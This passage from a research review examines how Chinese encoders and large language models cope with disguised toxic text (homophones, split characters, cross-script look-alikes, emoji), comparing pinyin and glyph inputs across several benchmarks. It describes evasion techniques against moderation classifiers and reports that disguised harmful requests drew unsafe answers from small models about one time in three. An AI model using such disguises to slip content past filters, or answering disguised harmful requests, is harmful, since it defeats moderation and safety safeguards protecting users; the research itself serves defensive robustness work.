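After homophone training, the pinyin model led the conventional model by 4.8 points on typed text, but it also led by 4.0 points on clean text, because the training had lowered the conventional model's clean score by 6 points. Most of the lead on typed text therefore reflects the pinyin model's smaller loss on clean positive pairs. On spoken text the lead was 6.6 points, so more of it may come from resistance to the errors.

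Homophone training did not help everywhere. On CMRC2018, it lowered RoBERTa's score from 69.78% to 59.30% on clean questions and from 60.84% to 53.04% on typed ones. Si and colleagues did not run ChineseBERT or RoCBert, so READIN does not test whether glyph information helps. They also did not score wrong letters and wrong word choices separately, so the results do not show whether homophone training helps with mistyped pinyin.

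### What pinyin and images could add

The judgements in this table about individual disguises are inferences from the encoders' designs, not measurements. The splitting, traditional, initials and skull examples come from Yang and colleagues, and the accent example from Si and colleagues.

| Disguise | Example | Help from pinyin | Help from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 精神病 → 米青礻申疒丙 | Sometimes | Some, if the model can match parts |
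| Accent | 浸信 (*jìn xìn*) → 情形 (*qíng xíng*) | Partial | None |
| Traditional characters | 乐 → 樂 | Strong | Varies |
| Initials | 杀人 (*shā rén*) → sr | Weak | None |
| Emoji | a skull for 杀 (kill) | Only for puns | Little |
| Foreign look-alike | 口 → ロ, a Japanese letter | None | Strong, if the model has an image of the symbol |

Splitting a character can preserve phonetic as well as visual clues, because many characters contain a part that hints at their pronunciation. The example disguises 精神病 (mental illness, here an insult). Of the six pieces, 青 (*qīng*), 申 (*shēn*) and 丙 (*bǐng*) sound nearly like the original *jīng shén bìng*. A phonetic channel could detect this similarity, although the other three pieces would interfere. ChineseBERT would struggle to match a standalone 青, which fills the square, with the 青 in the right half of 精, because it has separate weights for every pixel position.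 StyleBERT's list of parts suits this disguise best.

A graded representation of sound suits accent variation better than exact merging does. *Jin* and *qing* share the letters *i* and *n*, so RoCBert's phonetic vectors for them overlap, and ChineseBERT's convolution processes the letter pair *in* for both syllables. A tokenizer that merges only identical syllables does not guarantee any robustness to accent variation.

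The first letters of a word's pinyin don't preserve enough of its sound to identify it. The letters *sr* fit both 杀人 (kill someone) and 生日 (*shēng rì*, birthday), so a model has to infer the word from the surrounding sentence. RoCBert's phonetic vector for 杀 includes its vector for the letter *s*, but this is at most a weak clue.

A skull emoji is linked to 杀 (*shā*, kill) by its association with death, not by sound or shape. Other emoji are puns, such as a fist (拳, *quán*), which can stand for the second character of 女权 (*nǚquán*, women's rights). The phonetic channel would help with these only if someone had given the emoji a Chinese reading.

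The glyph channel should handle non-Chinese look-alikes well, but ChineseBERT gives all symbols outside its vocabulary the same image. RoCBert draws Chinese characters in SimSun and everything else in Arial, so two nearly identical shapes may be rendered somewhat differently. RoCBert was also trained on similar symbols, so this kind of substitution would not be entirely new to it.

### Leaving out one type at a time

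Researchers could test this directly by training a model on every perturbation type except one and then attacking it with the missing type. With RoCBert's nine types, this takes nine training runs, plus one with all the types and one with clean text only. To measure what pinyin and images contribute, researchers would do all eleven runs with each of four inputs: characters alone, characters with pinyin, characters with images, and all three. The total of 44 runs is feasible with small models like those Su and colleagues pretrained for their ablation.

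For a type *t*, the share of the protection that carries over from the other types is

transfer = (*S*₋ₜ − *S*₀) / (*S*₊ₜ − *S*₀)

Here *S*₀ is the score under attack after clean training, *S*₋ₜ the score after training on the other types of perturbation, and *S*₊ₜ the score after training that includes type *t*. If the three scores are 50%, 58% and 66%, training on the other types gives 8 of the 16 points gained when *t* is included, so the transfer is one half. If pinyin and glyph images help a model generalise, its transfer should be higher with them than without.

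Each run needs the same amount of altered text, and closely related types of perturbation, such as homophones and full pinyin, should be left out of training together. Naturally occurring disguises are harder to exclude. Web text contains traditional characters and abbreviations, so a pretrained model may already have been trained on them. This may be why traditional characters were the easiest disguise for most of the language models that Yang and colleagues tested.

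The test also needs harmless messages, because a classifier that treats any odd-looking text as toxic would seem to generalise perfectly if tested only on toxic messages. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on ten disguised examples, it detected over 98% of toxic messages with split characters, up from 59%, but it also flagged 31% of harmless messages, up from 3%. Native speakers found that it often misread the disguised text in the toxic messages it detected.

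No experiment appears to have trained a phonetic or glyph-aware Chinese encoder on some kinds of perturbation and tested it on another. Feng and colleagues altered Chinese test sets with look-alikes, sound-alikes, splitting and initials but left the training sets clean. Every type is therefore new to an ordinary BERT, so its results cannot show whether training on some types helps with another.

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, ran the experiment in English. They altered text in ten ways, including removing vowels, shuffling letters, inserting symbols, and misspelling words by sound or with look-alike letters. They trained RoBERTa on every type except the one being tested and compared this with training on the tested type alone. The table gives the average gain under attack in percentage points, relative to the model's clean score.

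| Task | Trained on the tested type | Trained on all other types | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Inference between sentences | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Toxic comments | 12 | 9 | 75% |

Training on other types of perturbation helped, but how much depended heavily on the task. Training on only one other type gave average gains of just 1, 3 and 7 points, so the variety of perturbations used in training matters.

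In the part-of-speech task, training on any one other type of perturbation lowered accuracy under phonetic misspellings by between 1 and 2.5 points. Training on look-alike letters lowered it by about 1.3 points. Resistance to look-alike letters, however, improved with training on almost every other type. For toxic comments, it rose by as much as 29 points when look-alikes were the type left out of training.

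These figures may not carry over to Chinese. The phonetic attack was weak, partly because many of its misspellings were identical to the original word. It lowered RoBERTa's score by at most 10 points, so there was little for any training to recover. English misspellings also change how a tokenizer divides a word, whereas a Chinese homophone usually replaces one character with another. RoBERTa has no phonetic or glyph channel, so the experiment measures how far training alone generalises and does not test whether pinyin and images would raise the share.

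## Do large language models still need pinyin or glyph information?

Large language models such as GPT-4o and Qwen are much bigger than ChineseBERT or RoCBert and generate text in response to a prompt. Most have no separate phonetic or glyph input. They receive ordinary tokens and can learn about sound and shape only from what people write about characters, such as dictionary entries and explanations of puns. Without changing the model, a user can supply phonetic information by adding pinyin to the prompt, or visual information by sending a picture of the text if the model accepts images.

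Both methods differ from building pinyin or glyph information into an encoder. ChineseBERT receives the pinyin of 克 at the same position as 克 itself. In a prompt, *ke bi de jing shen* follows 克比的精神 as extra tokens, and the model has to match the syllables to the characters. Because a program computes the pinyin from the altered characters, it adds no new information and only spells out what the model may already have learned. A picture usually replaces the text, whereas ChineseBERT uses glyph images together with the characters.

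### Two tests of pinyin in the prompt

Two studies of this method reached opposite conclusions. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) started with 4,582 sentences from an existing collection of Chinese forum posts, half of them offensive. A program replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence with homophones from a dictionary. For example, it turned 河南人 (*hénán rén*, people from Henan) into 贺楠仁 (*hènán rén*), and 太贱 (*tài jiàn*, "so vile") into 肽键, a chemistry term with the same pronunciation.

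The models had to decide whether each sentence was offensive, given the text, its pinyin or both. GPT-4o worked from the prompt alone, but Xiao and colleagues first fine-tuned the three smaller models on COLD, another Chinese dataset of offensive language. The table gives macro-F1 scores in per cent for the tests with Chinese instructions.

| Model | Clean, text | Clean, text and pinyin | Homophones, text | Homophones, text and pinyin | Homophones, pinyin only |
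|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 70.0 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 61.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.1 | 69.0 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 61.3 |

In Xiao and colleagues' results, adding pinyin made the three smaller models worse on the homophone sentences but improved GPT-4o's score by 1.4 points, and by 1.0 with English instructions. They write, however, that every model got worse. On clean sentences, pinyin lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.3 points with Chinese instructions and by 0.3 with English ones.

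With pinyin only, the three smaller models scored exactly the same on clean and altered sentences, presumably because the replacements left the pinyin unchanged. Like the NoIndex tokenizer, pinyin-only input gave these models complete protection against homophones, but it lowered clean accuracy more. GPT-4o's pinyin-only score, however, fell from 74.1 on the clean sentences to 72.3 on the altered ones. If the pinyin was identical, this 1.8-point drop is random variation between runs, and the 1.4-point gain from adding pinyin could be as well.

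*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) used disguises that people had written themselves. The team collected 500 comments from the social media platform RedNote, half of them offensive and all containing some replacement by sound. One comment, 这大厦避风了 ("this building is sheltered from the wind"), sounds much like an insult meaning "this idiot has gone crazy". Others use digits, such as 4 (*sì*) for 死 (*sǐ*, "die"), or Latin letters.

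Guo and colleagues added toneless pinyin to the prompts for two models they had not fine-tuned. They also prompted the models to reason step by step before answering.

| Model and prompt | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | False alarms (of 250) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 141 | 6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 157 | 6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o, text and pinyin | 125 | 9 | 65.1 |
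| Qwen2.5-32B, text | 119 | 37 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step-by-step reasoning | 149 | 20 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, text and pinyin | 105 | 39 | 66.8 |

Pinyin helped both models find more of the offensive comments, but also caused two or three extra false alarms. It brought their scores close to the 67.2 of o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Step-by-step reasoning made both models worse. When GPT-4o was given the sentence about the building sheltered from the wind, it checked for insults, wrote that it had found no homophones and concluded that the sentence was an ordinary description. Even with pinyin, GPT-4o missed half of the offensive comments.

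### Do natural disguises explain the difference?

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues report F1 for the offensive class only, while Xiao and colleagues average it over both classes. Averaging Guo and colleagues' results the same way gives gains from pinyin of 3.4 points for GPT-4o and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-32B. Both studies therefore found that pinyin slightly improved GPT-4o's results on disguised text. The remaining conflict is that Qwen2.5-32B improved while the three smaller models got worse.

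Guo and colleagues argue that computer-generated homophones are too simple to represent what people write. This is a good reason to test on real comments, but it does not by itself explain why pinyin helped more there. A dictionary homophone keeps the original syllable, so its pinyin matches that of the hidden word. In one of the real comments, the digit 3 (*sān*) stands for 傻 (*shǎ*, stupid), and the pinyin is only similar. On this reasoning, pinyin should have helped more with the artificial sentences.

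Which words are replaced may matter more. Xiao and colleagues' program replaced any word in its dictionary, including harmless ones, and could leave an insult readable. People disguise the insult itself, often as another real word, so that the text looks innocent until the reader sounds it out. READIN also found that human errors differ visibly from random homophones, although it studied typing and speech errors. Guo and colleagues do not report the gain from pinyin separately for characters, digits and letters, a breakdown that would have helped to test this.

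Fine-tuning is another possible explanation. The three smaller models learned the task on COLD's ordinary text, where pinyin only duplicates information in the characters, so the training did little to make them rely on it. RoChBert's graph vectors likewise reduced capped attacks far more when the training data also contained substitutions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had no such training in either study and could use the pinyin as suggested in the prompt.

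The prompts differed too. Guo and colleagues defined offensiveness in all of theirs, while Xiao and colleagues did not. Guo and colleagues also warned in their text-only prompt that the comment might contain homophones, but they omitted the warning from their pinyin prompt, so it cannot account for the improvement. Running the same models with the same prompts on both datasets would distinguish between most of these explanations, but neither team did this.

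### Text or picture?

The most detailed evidence on glyphs comes from *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Qwen and Intern on Chinese messages with two kinds of disguise. Character splitting turns 加 (add) into 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces parts of a character with similar symbols from other writing systems, so 加 becomes カロ, two Japanese letters.

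The models classified each message as hostile to a group, abusive, benign or too dependent on context to judge. Wang and colleagues gave each model the original and disguised versions under the same conditions, which made 176,916 pairs. When the models had classified the original correctly, they also classified the disguised version correctly 75.7% of the time. With the disguised versions, the share of harmful messages they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other messages they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

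Disguising the whole message did the most damage, leaving the models with 68.3% of their correct decisions. The models kept 77.3% when Wang and colleagues disguised only the words that determined the label, such as an insult, and 81.6% when only the other words were disguised. Disguising the insult therefore helps an evader more than disguising the words around it, though harmless-looking changes to those words also cause errors.

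The 75.7% figure can give an exaggerated impression, because overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points. The results for the four classes imply that the models agreed with the reference label on about 50% of the original messages. When the messages were disguised, about 12% of all decisions changed from right to wrong, and about 7% changed from wrong to right. Many messages were evidently borderline. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on the labels before discussion, with a kappa of 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues do not report running the models twice on the same original messages, so the disguises may not have caused some of the changes.

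The comparison of text and images uses a smaller set of 157 messages and covers only ten models on the image side, because the two from DeepSeek accept only text. The table shows the share of originally correct decisions that the models kept. The middle row, calculated from the results for individual models, removes the difference between the two groups of models.

| Input | Split characters | Cross-script substitution |
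|---|---|---|
| Text, all 12 models | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text, the 10 models that accept images | 82.6% | 76.1% |
| Picture, the same 10 models | 78.1% | 80.7% |

Pictures of the text helped against cross-script substitution but hurt with split characters, possibly because the two disguises cause different problems. As text, カロ reaches the model as tokens for Japanese letters, which have little connection with 加, but in a picture it looks almost the same as 力口. The text 力口 already contains the right parts, each with a Chinese token, and a picture adds the risk of misreading them. Both effects were strong for GPT-5.5. When the disguise covered the whole message, a picture raised its figure for cross-script substitution from 66.7% to 76.1% and lowered its figure for splitting from 83.0% to 71.2%.

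The differences between models are much larger than the difference between text and pictures. When fully split messages were given as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 98.1% of its correct decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 63.3% and Intern-S1-Pro kept 51.9%. Gemini also kept 91.5% with full cross-script substitution. Extra glyph information could therefore make little difference to Gemini, the best model in the study, on these two disguises. The study did not test later models, some of which may do better still.

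Wang and colleagues tested a picture in place of the text but did not test the two together. Each input helped with a different disguise, so a model that received both, as ChineseBERT and RoCBert do, might avoid some of the losses. The choice of font also matters. In a smaller experiment with the two Intern models, changing to a serif font lowered the figure for full cross-script substitution from 76.5% to 63.3% under one prompt but raised it from 64.3% to 68.4% under another.

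Warning the model that the text might be disguised improved the averages by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The Intern models benefited more. When every part of the message was disguised and the input was text, a warning raised their scores from 67.0% to 78.0% for splitting and from 54.8% to 63.0% for cross-script substitution. A prompt that also gave examples of altered characters helped less, raising them to 72.4% and 60.0%. A general warning may help some models as much as changing the input, without requiring extra resources.

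Two annotators who saw 572 disguised characters without context identified the original 99.13% of the time. Judging by the percentages for the two kinds of disguise, only about 30 of these were cross-script, so the evidence that people can read that kind is weaker than the total makes it seem.

### Reading, understanding and judging

A model can fail to read a disguised message, or it can read the message and still misjudge it. Wang and colleagues asked each model to copy the text, write out the intended message and then choose a label. They recorded the first step that went wrong.

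| Outcome | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Copied the visible text wrongly | 24.8% |
| Copied it correctly but recovered the wrong message | 12.0% |
| Recovered the message but chose the wrong label | 32.8% |
| All three steps correct | 30.4% |

Better information about glyphs would mainly help with the first two kinds of error. The third is the most common, but it includes messages that the models would have misjudged without any disguise and others that they had not really understood. Wang and colleagues counted a message as recovered if the model's reconstruction was at least 70% similar to the original, so a model could miss the decisive word and still pass. In one example, GPT-5.5 left 女木又 (女权, "women's rights", with the second character split) unchanged and called a hostile message benign. The study classifies this as an error of judgement.

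Models can also choose the right label without understanding the message. About 45% of the labels for disguised messages were correct, but all three steps were right in only 30% of answers. Xiao and colleagues saw this in their homophone tests too, where GPT-4o took part of one insult to be about domestic violence but still correctly called the sentence offensive. This may be good enough for a filter, but a correct label reached this way is weak evidence that the model would cope with a different disguise.

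### Smaller models

*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for a different kind of failure, unsafe answers to harmful requests. It covers ten models of at most 8 billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply or on a user's own device. The requests disguise sensitive words with pinyin, homophones and look-alikes, symbols such as emoji, or invisible characters. An attack counts as successful if the answer is unsafe, whether or not the model would have refused the undisguised request.

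Roughly one in three disguised requests received an unsafe answer. The disguises made the biggest difference to some of the safer models. For Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate was on average 48% higher, in relative terms, than for the same requests in plain Chinese across six subject areas. In adult content, the rate doubled from 38% to 76%. In privacy, where the starting rate was low, a 14% rise amounts to one more successful request out of about 150. For the three Hunyuan models, the rate changed little or fell slightly, because they often gave unsafe answers to the plain requests too.

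Zhou and colleagues break their results down by subject and question format, not by type of disguise, so their study does not show whether homophones cause more errors in small models than pinyin or symbols do. *Lost in Pronunciation* does give scores by type, and the table shows its F1 scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5 without added pinyin.

| Replacement | Number of comments | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
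|---|---|---|---|
| Other Chinese characters | 352 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Latin letters | 87 | 83.3 | 89.1 |
| Digits | 32 | 52.6 | 74.1 |
| A mixture | 29 | 71.4 | 87.5 |

Both models did worst on replacement with other characters. They did much better on Latin letters, perhaps because many of these form abbreviations that are common on the Chinese internet and so probably appeared in their training data. The figures for digits and mixtures are based on only about 30 comments each. The larger model did better on every type, but the gap between characters and letters was still more than 30 points.

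The CSSBench failures may come from refusal training that does not cover disguised words, rather than from missing information about sound or shape. To give a harmful answer to an open question, a model usually has to recover the disguised word or guess it from context. If refusal training is the problem, adding pinyin would supply information the model already has, and training it to refuse disguised requests would be more useful. This argument does not apply to the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can answer without understanding.

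### Models that read only pixels

Pixel-based language models replace tokens with images. They receive text as an image cut into small squares and generate new text by drawing the next squares. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained such models on eight languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each square is 32×32 pixels and holds about one Chinese character. Like GlyphCRM, MIXAR can process any character that its fonts can draw, but it has no information about pronunciation and so no special protection against homophones.

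MIXAR's results on Chinese text are mixed. The larger version, with 477 million parameters, sorted sentences by topic with 77.6% accuracy. A token-based model trained on the same text scored 65.9% with only 124 million parameters, and a MIXAR of about that size scored 56.1%. On the Chinese part of XNLI, a test of inference between sentences, the larger MIXAR scored 66.6%, well below the 79.6% that Sun and colleagues reported for ChineseBERT in 2021. When asked to write short answers to simple questions in Chinese, the larger MIXAR was right only 1.4% of the time.

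Hu and colleagues tested robustness only in English. They replaced letters with look-alikes from a standard Unicode list, using only substitutes that resembled the originals in MIXAR's fonts. With 10% of letters replaced, the MIXAR models kept between 54% and 83% of their clean accuracy, while two token-based models kept between 26% and 56%. With 20% replaced, the larger MIXAR's accuracy on the simple questions fell from 34.6% on clean text to 11.4%, still above the token-based models' 8.0% and 4.2%.

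The advantage also depends on the font. MIXAR's accuracy fell sharply when either the symbols or the whole text appeared in a font absent from its training data. The English results support the idea that reading pixels protects against visual substitution, but they don't show how well it works for Chinese, where a single stroke can distinguish two characters and splitting a character into its parts changes the number of squares.

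Pixels can also supplement tokens instead of replacing them. According to Hu and colleagues, Lotz and colleagues (2025) added pixel information to existing language models and made them more robust, including in logographic scripts, a category that covers Chinese. This approach is closer to ChineseBERT's glyph channel than MIXAR is, but Hu and colleagues note that it makes training more cumbersome.

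### The missing comparison with ChineseBERT and RoCBert

None of these five studies tests a large language model against ChineseBERT or RoCBert on the same disguised messages. *ToxiCloakCN* comes closest, because it includes COLDetector, a BERT classifier without phonetic or glyph inputs. Xiao and colleagues trained both COLDetector and their three smaller language models on COLD. COLDetector's macro-F1 fell from 62.5 on clean sentences to 58.2 on those with homophones, while the language models, given only the text and instructions in Chinese, fell from between 68.9 and 70.0 to about 67. The language models scored higher and lost somewhat less to the homophones, without any pinyin. This comparison shows how far a plain BERT falls behind, but RoCBert might have closed part of the gap.

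Scores from separate studies cannot fill this gap. RoCBert was fine-tuned on messages from the same platform as the toxic messages it was tested on, whereas GPT-4o received no labelled examples in *ToxiCloakCN*. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same examples and the same disguises. It would also report how much computation each model needs, since even LLaMA-3-8B has more than 50 times as many parameters as ChineseBERT-base.

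Some recent work trains language models on disguised text instead of adding a pinyin or glyph input. According to Wang and colleagues, *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) improves detection by modelling the links among a character's written form, sound and meaning. But in Yang, Cui and colleagues' ToxiBenchCN project, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on disguised examples made it flag far more harmless messages. A comparison with RoCBert would therefore need to include harmless disguised messages, such as the RedNote comments in which people jokingly write 李姐 (*lǐ jiě*, "Sister Li") for 理解 (*lǐ jiě*, "understand").
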